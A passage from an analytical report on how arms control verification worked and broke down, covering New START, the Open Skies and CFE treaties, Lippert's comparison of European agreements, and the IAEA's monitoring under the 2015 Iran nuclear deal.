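*Life after New START* (2026), on the blog russianforces, argues that accepting the offer as it stood would have been a problem, even though the United States already knew what it needed to know about Russian forces. Verification also has symbolic value, because accepting it shows that a state takes its obligations seriously. The post proposes that Washington counter by offering to keep to the limits if Moscow resumed data exchanges and notifications, which do not require a treaty. Inspections do require one, mostly because inspectors need legal immunity in the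 host country. According to the post, Russia would probably have refused, but the United States would at least have shown good faith.

Washington made no formal reply before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). American officials wanted an agreement that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed keeping the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Later in February, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the limits and that the decision was still the president's, according to the Libertarian Institute's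 *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026).

By August there was no dialogue, and a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their statement. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, Kommersant reported. On December 5 Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, doubted that returning to the old arrangements would be useful, according to Kommersant. The one-year period that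 Putin proposed ends on February 5, 2027.

### A pause that needed consent to end

Before the pause of March 2020, a government that wanted to end inspections had to turn away a team with a clear right to enter. Neither government meant any harm by the pause, but after it the government that wanted inspections had to restart them, which in practice meant agreeing with the other side on flights, visas and health rules. The legal right to inspect remained, and the United States relied on it when it declined to renew the pause. Russia treated the restart as a matter for negotiation and complained that Washington was acting "without prior arrangement".

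The pause also made refusal look less drastic, because Russia could present its exemption as an extension of something both sides had already accepted. It described its later steps in similar terms, saying it had only postponed the commission's meeting and had suspended the treaty without withdrawing. Russia reversed none of these steps before the treaty expired.

The two countries never paused their data exchanges, which makes the exchanges a rough comparison for the inspections. *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* (Bugos, 2022) reports that both countries sent their figures on schedule on March 1, 2022, days after the invasion of Ukraine. The exchanges continued until Russia suspended the treaty almost a year later. This suggests that a routine still under way can survive a shock that would make it very hard to restart once stopped. But sending a file requires no visa or air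 route, and it reveals less than a visit. Even without the pandemic, inspections would have faced the airspace closures of 2022, and the suspension would probably have ended them in 2023.

Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* argues that treaties follow geopolitics and cannot override it. On that view, the pause made little difference to the outcome. It probably did prevent some inspections in 2021 and 2022, which would have provided a more recent count of Russian warheads. The two countries also lost experience because of the pause. Elliott said that experienced people used to train the next generation but no longer do, although the two countries could rebuild that training.

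## Open Skies: one withdrawal answered by another

Inspections under New START stopped years before the treaty lost its legal force. Under the Open Skies Treaty, by contrast, foreign aircraft were still photographing Russia in February 2020, three months before the United States announced that it would leave. Russia left thirteen months after the United States did.

### How a flight worked

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory, to make a surprise attack harder. Moscow objected that the flights would be used for spying. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and 24 countries signed a treaty in March 1992. The treaty entered into force almost ten years later.

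The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) gave each party an active quota of flights it could make and a passive quota of flights it had to accept. A country could fly over another only as often as the other could fly over it. Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that the United States had a quota of 42 flights a year, and that Russia and Belarus shared a quota of the same size. Every other party had 12 or fewer. By 2020 the parties had made more than 1,500 flights.

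A country that wanted to fly a mission had to give at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived. The host could inspect the aircraft and its sensors, or insist on providing its own aircraft. The team submitted its route at least 24 hours before takeoff, and the host had four hours to accept it or propose changes. The team had to complete the flight within 96 hours of its scheduled arrival in the country. The host's officers flew along as monitors, and afterward both governments signed a report that went to every party. The parties could share the images among themselves.

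The treaty's negotiators handled the transparency-security trade-off by opening all of each party's territory to observation but limiting the detail in the images. No government could declare a military base off limits. Ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate, could be no finer than 30 centimeters for cameras, 50 centimeters for infrared scanners and three meters for radar. Aircraft also could not circle over one spot.

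### Borders, distances and airfields

The treaty's consultative commission in Vienna resolved most disagreements, but a few lasted for years, including one over Georgia. Flights had to stay at least 10 kilometers from the border with any country outside the treaty. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognized the independence of two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and from 2010 it applied this rule to its border with them. The United States and other parties rejected this because they considered both regions part of Georgia.

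Georgia banned Russian flights in 2012. In 2018 Russia offered to open the border strip if Georgia let Russian aircraft back in, but the two countries reached no agreement. The dispute also prevented the treaty's members from agreeing on quotas for 2018, and no regular flights took place that year. Under the treaty, the previous year's quotas carry over in such a deadlock, but this rule did not prevent the halt in flights.

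Another dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily militarized Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights there to 500 kilometers, arguing that a Polish flight had endangered civil aviation. Other parties considered the limit a violation. In 2017 the United States responded to Russian restrictions by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, where the US Pacific Fleet is based, and ending overnight accommodation at two air bases. Russia then reduced the number of airfields open to American aircraft. In September 2019 it refused a joint American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise, citing flight safety.

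Some of these disputes were easing by early 2020. In February Russia allowed Estonia, Lithuania and the United States to fly 505 kilometers over Kaliningrad, although it may have been trying to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty. In March the American ambassador to the OSCE reported that Russia had also promised to be less reluctant about flights over military exercises.

The American aircraft were another weak point. Germany and Russia had bought new ones, while the US Air Force relied on two old OC-135Bs. Davis cites an April 2020 report that only one was available. The Air Force had a budget for two replacements but canceled them after the US decided to leave the treaty.

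American commanders worried about what Russia learned from its flights. In 2015 the head of US Strategic Command called the treaty "a critical component of Russia's intelligence collection capability". Two years later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought there was a compelling argument that Russia benefited more than the United States. But *The Crash of Open Skies*, a paper from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes the treaty as having seemed to favor Washington from the outset, because NATO members flew over Russia more often than Russia flew over them.

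### The American exit

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the U.S. withdrawal on May 21, 2020, and it took effect on November 22, after the six months' notice the treaty required. The administration argued mainly that Russia had violated the treaty for years and used the flights to collect images for targeting critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe, while the United States gained no intelligence from them. Pompeo offered to reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance.

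That offer would have been hard for Russia to take up. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), in the American Journal of International Law, notes that several of the complaints involved disputes much larger than the treaty. One complaint was about an Open Skies refueling airfield that Russia had designated in occupied Crimea. Russia could have lifted the limit over Kaliningrad without losing face, but changing its position on Crimea or the Georgian regions would have meant giving up territorial claims.

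The targeting charge was weaker than the complaints about access. The treaty did not forbid using the images for targeting, and the administration published few details. The Strategist's *Withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty confirms US foreign policy decay under Trump*, an Australian commentary, adds that Russian satellites could already take better pictures than the aircraft. Critics also argued that satellites had made the flights redundant, which is hard to reconcile with the targeting charge, since Russia had good satellites too.

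European allies agreed with the United States that Russia was violating the treaty, but disagreed with the US decision to withdraw. Twelve governments, ten of them in NATO, expressed regret at the decision and said they would keep implementing the treaty. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that the violations did not justify leaving, and that he and his French, Polish and British counterparts had repeatedly told Pompeo so.

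### The missing 120 days

In December 2019 Congress had passed a law to slow any US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. It required the secretaries of state and defense to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave formal notice to the other parties. The secretaries sent their letter on May 22, 2020, and the administration gave formal notice without waiting the 120 days. The Justice Department had advised that the waiting period unconstitutionally interfered with the president's exclusive authority to carry out treaties and conduct diplomacy, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) sets out its reasoning. The House Foreign Affairs Committee accused the administration of breaking the law, while the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee supported the withdrawal.

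Together with the treaty's own notice period, the delay would have moved the exit to March 2021, two months into the next presidential term. Joe Biden, who condemned the withdrawal during his campaign, could then have canceled it. Because the exit took effect before his term began, he would have had to rejoin the treaty, which normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress has since tried a stricter rule for NATO, with a 2023 law that bars a president from withdrawing from the alliance unilaterally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*.

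### Russia's conditions

Russia at first prepared to stay in the treaty. In October 2020 it agreed to the quotas for the following year and moved to Europe the flights it would have made over the United States. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes how this changed. On November 12, Lavrov demanded written, legally binding assurances that the remaining parties would not close any of their territory to Russian flights, including areas with American bases, and would not pass images of Russia to the United States. Russia stopped making flights itself and introduced quarantine rules that made it practically impossible for others to fly over Russia on time.

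On December 11 Russia submitted a draft decision to the commission, which planned to discuss it on January 25. On December 22 Russia asked the other parties to accept the draft in binding form before January 1 and said it would otherwise begin to withdraw. Sixteen European states refused but offered to keep talking. On January 15, 2021, ten days before the planned meeting, Russia announced that it was starting its domestic withdrawal procedures.

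Russia then took five months to give formal notice. Russian officials said they could still adjust the decision if Washington clearly signaled that it would return, but they refused any special procedure to make returning easier. In March the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was violating would send the "wrong message". On May 27 the Biden administration told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin, and Russia gave notice on June 18.

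Sokov (2021) argues in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* that Russia's exit was not inevitable and had both political motives and a practical one, the fear that Washington would keep getting images through its allies. The timing fits both kinds of motive. Russia's ultimatum expired in ten days, over the Christmas holidays, which looks more like preparation for leaving than an attempt to reach agreement. But Russia had little reason to wait until June to give formal notice unless an American return could have changed its mind.

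### Watched without watching back

The American exit changed what each side could see, even though Russia's obligations to the other parties stayed the same.

| | Both in the treaty | After the US exit | After Russia's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian flights over the United States | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Russian flights over US allies in Europe | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
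| Allied flights over Russia | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| American access to new treaty images of Russia | Direct | Only if an ally passed them on | None |

When one country leaves a two-country treaty, both lose the right to observe each other under it. Open Skies had 32 parties besides the United States and Russia, most of them American allies. After the United States left, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but those allies could still fly over Russia. If they shared their images, the United States would keep much of what it had before. Putin complained in December 2020 that NATO members would make everything available to "our US partners".

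A promise from the allies not to forward images to Washington could not have removed this fear, because images are easy to copy and no inspection would show whether a government had sent one. The allies were also already discussing imagery with the Americans, who planned to give them pictures to fill the gaps left by the US withdrawal.

In May 2020, a group of 16 retired European commanders and defense ministers saw the opposite imbalance, warning that Russia could still observe American forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Their warning and Putin's complaint are compatible because they depend on different assumptions about whether the allies would share their images with the United States. The United States would lose more if they didn't, and Russia would lose more if they did, so each rival could reasonably expect to be at a disadvantage.

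### The remaining 32 parties

Almost a third of all flights, and more than half of Canada's, had gone over Russia and Belarus. NATO members do not fly over each other under the treaty, so Graef expected them to turn to Belarus and Ukraine, and possibly to Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. But Belarus ruled out any flights in 2022, and Russia's invasion made Ukraine a war zone two months after the Russian exit took effect. At the end of 2021 the parties had not agreed on quotas for the next year. Only eight had certified aircraft, and two of the eight, Canada and France, shared a single set of sensors.

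The treaty has nevertheless survived. Its commission still exists in 2026, and the German foreign ministry's disarmament report for 2025 includes a table of measures under Open Skies. Some experts have suggested using the flights for environmental monitoring and disaster relief. Germany did something similar outside the treaty in July 2021, when its new Open Skies aircraft photographed flood damage.

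Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that international organizations generally survive withdrawals, but can end sooner when founding members leave. Open Skies lost two of its original signatories and still exists in law, but it no longer lets Washington and Moscow observe each other, which was Eisenhower's aim.

### Satellites and shared images

The claim that satellites had made the flights redundant predates the treaty's entry into force. In 1993 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected the treaty to be of "marginal direct benefit" to the United States, because satellites had partly overtaken the original idea. Davis agrees that military and commercial satellites often take pictures at least as good as those from the aircraft. But satellites follow fixed orbits, whereas a flight team can choose its route, and satellites with ordinary cameras cannot photograph the ground through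 clouds.

Most parties also had little or no access to satellites, which is why two researchers in Hamburg, quoted by The Moscow Times (2021), warned that the American exit would be an important loss for European allies. Washington planned to send them its own pictures, but they would then depend on what it chose to share. A treaty flight gave a small country evidence it had collected itself. The host would also have found it hard to dismiss the pictures as fakes, since it had inspected the sensors, put its officers on board and signed the report.

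The redundancy claim is therefore mostly right for the United States but wrong for most of its allies. The Biden administration's decision not to return suggests that the United States could manage without the images. For the allies, the flights' value depended heavily on access to Russia, which they lost because the United States, the party that needed the images least, withdrew.

### The price of leaving

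A country that leaves a treaty can also lose future cooperation. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) measures this using 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. States left such treaties unilaterally 572 times in that period. Schmidt uses only the first exit from each treaty, 222 in all, because one exit makes others more likely.

For each exit, he counts other states' yearly ratifications of treaties that the departing state had already joined. He compares members of the abandoned treaty with similar non-members, before and after the exit. On average, members' ratifications fell by 7.9% relative to those of non-members over seven years. For a typical treaty with about 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications than the 368 they would together have made in that time.

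Schmidt uses the comparison to test three explanations. Ratifications mostly did not start to fall before the withdrawal, which is evidence against the idea that withdrawal is only a symptom of worsening relations. Non-members did not change their behavior, which is evidence against damage to the state's general reputation. Schmidt concludes that direct experience of the broken commitment explains the effect. The effect was larger when a major power left, and exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation in other areas.

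The study supports the idea that Washington's withdrawal hurt its relations with its partners, but it provides much less evidence about rivals. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and the data end a decade before the Open Skies withdrawals. The design also excludes Russia's departure, the most important event here, because it followed another state's exit. Bilateral treaties such as New START are left out too, because the records often do not show which side ended them.

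Ratifying a treaty that a former partner has joined is also a much smaller step than letting in that partner's inspectors. The case that Schmidt examines most closely, France's 1966 departure from NATO's agreement on the status of foreign forces, was a quarrel among allies. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials not to retaliate, although some pushed for tougher terms. NATO members' ratifications of treaties with France fell, then recovered by 1972. The Soviet Union, which had never joined the agreement, treated the quarrel as an opportunity, and its ambassador in Paris offered France an alliance or a non-aggression treaty.

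## Conventional forces in Europe: limits that stopped matching the alliances

Unlike the Open Skies Treaty, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped weapons, so its rules could go out of date when armies or alliances changed. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on November 19, 1990, and its limits were based on a Europe split between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. By the time it entered into force two years later, neither the Warsaw Pact nor the Soviet Union existed.

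### Equal ceilings for two blocs

The treaty's main aim was to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large-scale offensive in Europe. The Warsaw Pact had more heavy weapons than NATO, so equal ceilings forced it to make deeper cuts. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, Americans saw the outcome as a great success, while conservative Soviet leaders thought Mikhail Gorbachev had conceded too much.

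The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (UK Foreign Office, 1993) limited five classes of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It set these limits for two groups of states and named the members of each.

| Class of weapon | Each bloc | Any one country | Each bloc, innermost zone | Each bloc, flanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 7,500 | 4,700 |
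| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 11,250 | 5,900 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | No limit | No limit |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | No limit | No limit |

The members of each bloc divided its ceiling among themselves, which in effect created national limits. The zones were nested, with the tightest limits in the center, from the Low Countries through Germany to Poland and Hungary. Separate limits on the northern and southern flanks were meant to keep either side from attacking around the edges. The limits in the table for the innermost zone and the flanks covered only weapons in active units, while a wider central zone also had limits that included stored weapons.

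### Inspections by percentage

The parties exchanged data on their forces every year and notified each other of changes. The number of inspections each party had to accept depended on how many units and sites it declared. The *Protocol on Inspection* (Federation of American Scientists) set the quota at 20% of the declared units and sites in the first 120 days, 10% a year during three years of reductions, 20% in the next 120 days and 15% a year after that.

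A country with 200 declared units, for example, would receive up to 30 inspections a year in the last phase. About seven of these could be challenge inspections, for which the inspectors chose an area of up to 65 square kilometers. No state could use more than half of the quota. Hosts could restrict or refuse access to "sensitive points", a form of managed access, but they had no right to refuse inspections of weapons destruction.

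By these measures the regime worked very well. The Arms Control Association reports that the parties eliminated more than 52,000 weapons from 1992 through 2008 and carried out about 6,000 inspections. Many countries cut more than they had to. NATO judged that the reductions had "virtually eliminated" the structural capability for an offensive.

### NATO members in the eastern group

In May 1992 eight Soviet successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves. A harder problem arose when former Warsaw Pact countries joined NATO, because the treaty text still placed them in the eastern group. After Poland joined in 1999, its tanks counted on paper toward the same ceiling as Russia's. The treaty also limited inspections within a group, so Poland could still inspect Russia only five times a year.

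By January 2007, six former Warsaw Pact members of the treaty had joined NATO. According to the Arms Control Association, NATO's 22 treaty members then had combined limits of 101,697 weapons, whereas the 1990 treaty had set ceilings for each bloc that added up to 78,800. These countries held 61,281 weapons, fewer in total than even the original ceilings allowed. Russia held 23,266, against a limit of 28,216. The treaty was designed for parity, but NATO's members now had more than two and a half times as many weapons as Russia, although NATO had not built up its forces to gain this advantage.

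The treaty's negotiators had foreseen that a country might change sides. If a country announced that it would, any party could demand an extraordinary conference, which had to open within 15 days. But the treaty had no formula for recalculating the ceilings, and amendments needed every party's approval. The treaty's consultative commission, the Joint Consultative Group, also decided by consensus.

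Russia also objected to the flank limits. Only Russia and Ukraine had specific limits on where they could put weapons within their own territory. In 1996 the parties shrank the area under the original flank limits and allowed Russia more weapons in the old, larger area. Russia exceeded the new limits too, though it stayed within its overall allowance and called the excess temporary.

### The adapted treaty of 1999

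In November 1999 the parties, now 30, signed an agreement in Istanbul to replace the bloc limits. Each country would have a national ceiling for its own weapons and a territorial ceiling for all tanks, armored vehicles and artillery on its soil, including those of foreign forces. Foreign forces would need the host's consent in advance. The inspection quota would rise to 20%, and other countries could join.

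All 30 parties had to ratify the adapted treaty before it could take effect. NATO members refused until Russia met the new weapons limits and kept its promises, made at the same summit, to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. This linked ratification to political commitments outside the treaty. In 2002 NATO accepted that Russia had met the limits but kept the condition about Georgia and Moldova. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan and Russia completed ratification. Ukraine ratified but never deposited the document.

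The delay also had the side effect of keeping new NATO members outside the treaty's limits. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia joined NATO in 2004 but did not belong to the CFE treaty, which had no provision for new members. They could accept limits only under the adapted treaty, which their allies were holding up. As a result, three NATO countries bordering Russia had no treaty limits on their own weapons or on allied weapons stationed there.

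NATO would have given up little military freedom by ratifying the adapted treaty. Its members' combined limits would have been 92,678 weapons, about 50% more than they held in 2007. But they would have lost their main means of pressing Russia to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

### From suspension to withdrawal

The Dutch government keeps the treaty's official records, and its *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reproduces the notices that governments sent. In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the treaty after 150 days, the notice period for withdrawal. Six states objected. The United States argued that the treaty had no suspension clause and that general international law did not justify suspension either. Russia replied that the right to leave a treaty includes the lesser right to suspend it.

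From December 12, 2007, Russia sent no data and admitted no inspectors. It said it had no plans for a build-up but no longer considered itself bound by the limits. NATO members declared that they would continue to implement the treaty, and they did so for almost four years even though Russia did not. In 2010 the Obama administration began seeking a framework for new negotiations. The talks stalled in mid-2011 because Russia rejected both the principle of host consent and a return to the original treaty.

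On November 22, 2011, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped sending data and notifications to Russia and stopped accepting its inspectors. Moldova took similar steps in December. All four continued to carry out the treaty with its other members. Britain said in its notice that it hoped this would encourage Russia to resume its obligations. Russia did not, and in 2015 it also stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group, as Meduza reported.

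Russia gave notice of withdrawal on June 9, 2023, and left on November 7. NATO responded that it "would be unsustainable" for its members to keep to the treaty while Russia did not. The American, British, French, Dutch and Italian suspensions took effect a month later, and other allies followed over the next year. In December 2025 Kazakhstan notified the Dutch government that it was suspending the treaty. By then, 26 of the 29 remaining parties had sent such notices. The official record contains none from Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine.

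Sullivan said the suspensions would also remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises. According to the Arms Control Association, NATO could now station forces more freely on its flanks, for example in Romania and Bulgaria, and would no longer have to share information about deployments with countries close to Russia. One of these was Belarus, which had supported the invasion of Ukraine but still belonged to the treaty. NATO had reason to fear that Belarus would pass this information to Moscow, much as Russia had feared that NATO allies would pass Open Skies images to Washington.

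### Who caused the breakdown

In its withdrawal notice, Russia blamed NATO, arguing that the alliance had repeatedly circumvented or exceeded the treaty's group limits by adding members without any change in the groups. Russia also complained that NATO members had not ratified the adapted treaty. It called it "the last straw" that Finland, which was not a party to the CFE treaty, had joined NATO in April 2023.

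Western governments blamed Russia's conduct. NATO accused Russia of disregarding reciprocity, verification and host consent. The United States argued in its notice that a full-scale war by one party against another was exactly what the treaty had been designed to prevent, and that the signatories would never have limited their own forces without a similar limit on Russia's. In its *Press Release Regarding the Russian Federation's Decision to Withdraw* (2023), the Turkish Foreign Ministry said European security had eroded mainly since 2007, the year Russia suspended the treaty.

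The Russian account is stronger for 2007 than for 2023. All the parties had signed the adapted treaty, which acknowledged that the bloc limits needed replacing, and NATO's condition kept the old limits in force. But Russia could have met that condition by withdrawing its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and in 2007 NATO's holdings were far below its limits. The Western account explains the suspensions of 2023 well, since Russia had invaded Ukraine and then left the treaty, but it explains less well why Russia had stopped taking part more than 14 years before that invasion.

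### Accurate counts for an outdated comparison

An inspector at a Polish tank base in 2005 could confirm that Poland had declared its tanks correctly and was within its national limit. But those tanks still counted toward the ceiling for an eastern bloc that no longer existed. The inspection was sound, but the treaty used the count to compare the two blocs, and that comparison no longer showed either side how strong its rival was.

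The main change under the CFE treaty was that Russia benefited less, whereas under New START it came to see inspections as a danger to its bases. Russia had accepted CFE limits on its own forces in return for limits on an opposing alliance, and the alliance's limits became looser as it grew. In the earlier invented example, restraint was worth 10 to each side, and an access level of 0.5 with k = 4 left each with a net gain of 2. If restraint is worth only 7, the same inspections leave each side with a loss of 1.

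After Russia withdrew, the other side had the same problem. In its notice of suspension, Germany described its remaining obligations as largely unilateral and "deprived of their most substantial reward". Better inspections could not have solved this for either side. The parties needed to update the limits, but under the CFE treaty any one of them could block an update. A compute threshold that technical progress had overtaken would need updating in the same way.

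### Lippert's comparison of European agreements

In his Leiden University doctoral thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) examines why some agreements between European rivals last and others fail. He uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that regularly go with a particular outcome. In one version of the analysis, which covers 22 agreements since the First World War, he counts 13 successes, five partial successes and four failures.

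Each agreement gets a score from 0 to 1 on four conditions: whether it involves rival great powers, whether it limits the parties' armed forces nationwide, whether it demilitarizes a particular area (such as an island or a border strip), and how much authority it delegates to an outside body.

One combination of conditions associated with failure is great-power rivalry and national limits without a demilitarized area or delegation. The London naval treaties of the 1930s, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the 1987 missile treaty and the CFE treaty all fit this combination. Lippert's analysis treats this as support for two hypotheses, that rivalry leads to failure when combined with national limits and when combined with a lack of delegation. But the same four agreements support both, so it is impossible to tell from them which condition matters. The missile treaty also has a success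 score of 0.6, which makes it more of a success than a failure.

Other cases suggest that neither pair of conditions is enough on its own to make an agreement fail. Agreements on Spitsbergen, the Åland Islands and the Turkish Straits succeeded despite great-power rivalry and little or no delegation, but they demilitarized specific places and set no national limits. The 1990 settlement on Germany also counts as a success, although it combined great-power rivalry with national limits.

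The analysis did not identify two hypothesized paths to success: delegation combined with demilitarization, and delegation combined with great-power rivalry. The agreements on Kosovo in 1999, Georgia in 2008 and eastern Ukraine in 2015 have identical scores on all four conditions, but the Kosovo and Georgia agreements count as successes, while the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine failed.

The results also depend on which agreements are included. In the thesis's version with 19 cases, delegation is sufficient for success, and great-power rivalry is not consistently sufficient for failure. In a separate chapter, Lippert scores delegation from 0 to 9 and finds only a weak correlation with success. The CFE treaty gets 0.25 because its Joint Consultative Group had no staff or headquarters, while the Minsk agreements get 6.5. With so few cases, judging one or two differently can change a result,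 and Lippert acknowledges that adding even a handful might change it too.

Lippert's definition of success is another limitation. It depends mainly on whether the rivals go to war over the issues the agreement was meant to settle. An agreement can be a partial success if war comes only after about 15 years, or if parties withdraw without fighting each other. By this standard the CFE treaty is a partial success, because NATO and Russia have not attacked each other. Yet Lippert also argues that the breakdown of conventional arms control was a major reason for Putin's decision to invade Ukraine, which was also a party to the treaty. The definition does not measure whether inspections take place, so the treaty counts as a partial success even for the years after 2007, when nobody could use it to inspect a Russian base.

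## The Iran nuclear deal: monitoring exchanged for sanctions relief

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and unusually deep monitoring by the IAEA, and in return the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted sanctions. This differed from the inspection agreements between the United States and Russia and from the limits in the CFE treaty, where each side accepted the same kind of obligation it asked of the other. When the United States brought its sanctions back, Iran had none of its own to restore, so it could only withdraw its concessions, including the inspectors' access.

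### The terms of the exchange

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Fast-spinning machines called centrifuges enrich it to 3–5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The early stages take most of the work, so uranium at 60% needs little more to reach weapons grade.

Iran negotiated the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for 15 years, and to take about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service for ten years. American officials calculated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. The warning time depended on both the limits and the inspections, which were supposed to reveal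 any such attempt early.

Iran had to act first. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints Security Council Resolution 2231, under which the earlier UN resolutions against Iran would end once the IAEA had reported on Iran's first steps. The IAEA submitted that report in January 2016. Resolution 2231 was due to end in October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption.

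### Three layers of monitoring

Inspectors in Iran worked under three sets of rules, which failed at different times.

| Layer | Legal basis | What inspectors could check | When it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguards | Agreement in force since 1974, required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Declared nuclear material and facilities | June 2025 at the bombed sites; February 2026 at nearly all the others |
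| Additional Protocol | Signed in 2003 but never ratified; Iran applied it voluntarily | Other locations too, to look for undeclared activity | February 2021 |
| Measures specific to the deal | The 2015 deal | Centrifuge workshops, uranium ore concentrate, heavy water | Access in February 2021; many cameras in June 2022 |

Basic safeguards work like an audit. Iran reports its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and inspectors check the reports on site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 declared facilities and one smaller location. One safeguards rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build it. The older version required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the newer rule in February 2021, although the IAEA maintains that Iran cannot change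 it alone.

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to places a state has not declared. Without it, the agency says it cannot credibly assure anyone that Iran has no secret nuclear material or activities. The measures specific to the deal covered the supply chain a secret plant would need, including the workshops that make centrifuge rotors. Iran could have built such a plant without touching any declared uranium, so basic safeguards alone would probably have missed the early stages.

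### From the American exit to the missing cameras

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, which he could do alone because it was not a Senate-approved treaty. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year while European governments tried, mostly without success, to preserve the deal's economic benefits.

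From May 2019 Iran abandoned the limits in steps about two months apart. In July it exceeded the 300-kilogram cap and then the 3.67% enrichment limit. It lifted its restrictions on centrifuge research in September and resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, in November. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any operational limits. At each stage it offered to return to the deal if it received the promised economic benefits.

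Inspectors were present throughout. Iran wanted its breaches to put pressure on the other parties, whereas the cheater in Coe and Vaynman's model tries to surprise them. The pressure depended on the other parties believing that the breaches were real, and the IAEA's reports made the breaches credible.

In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering an end to the extra monitoring unless the country received relief from oil and banking sanctions. The relief did not come, and on February 23, 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the measures specific to the deal. Iran and the agency had agreed that, as a temporary substitute, cameras would keep recording at some sites, but Iran would hold the recordings and hand them over only if sanctions were lifted. In April Iran began enriching uranium to 60%.

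The arrangement let Iran use the recordings as leverage. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* recounts that in September 2021 Western powers dropped a planned rebuke by the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors just after Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring. In June 2022 the board rebuked Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would no longer be able to piece together what had happened.

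### Continuity of knowledge

Grossi's warning was about continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to an item since inspectors last checked it. Inspectors might weigh a container of uranium, seal it and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows nothing unusual, they do not have to measure the contents again. After a gap in the record, they can no longer assume that the contents are unchanged.

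For uranium, inspectors can partly repair the damage by measuring everything again. If they find the full amount, most of the doubt disappears. If some is missing, they need evidence beyond the new measurement to work out whether it was destroyed, buried or taken away.

Centrifuges are harder, because inspectors do not know how many to look for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they last counted 1,000 rotors and that the workshops can make up to 100 a month. After a year without monitoring, the country could have anywhere from 1,000 to 2,200. If it then presents 1,500, the inspectors can confirm that these exist, but up to 700 more could be somewhere else. Purchase records and interviews might narrow the range, but the country under suspicion would supply most of that evidence. Better access later would not show what the workshops made during the unmonitored year.

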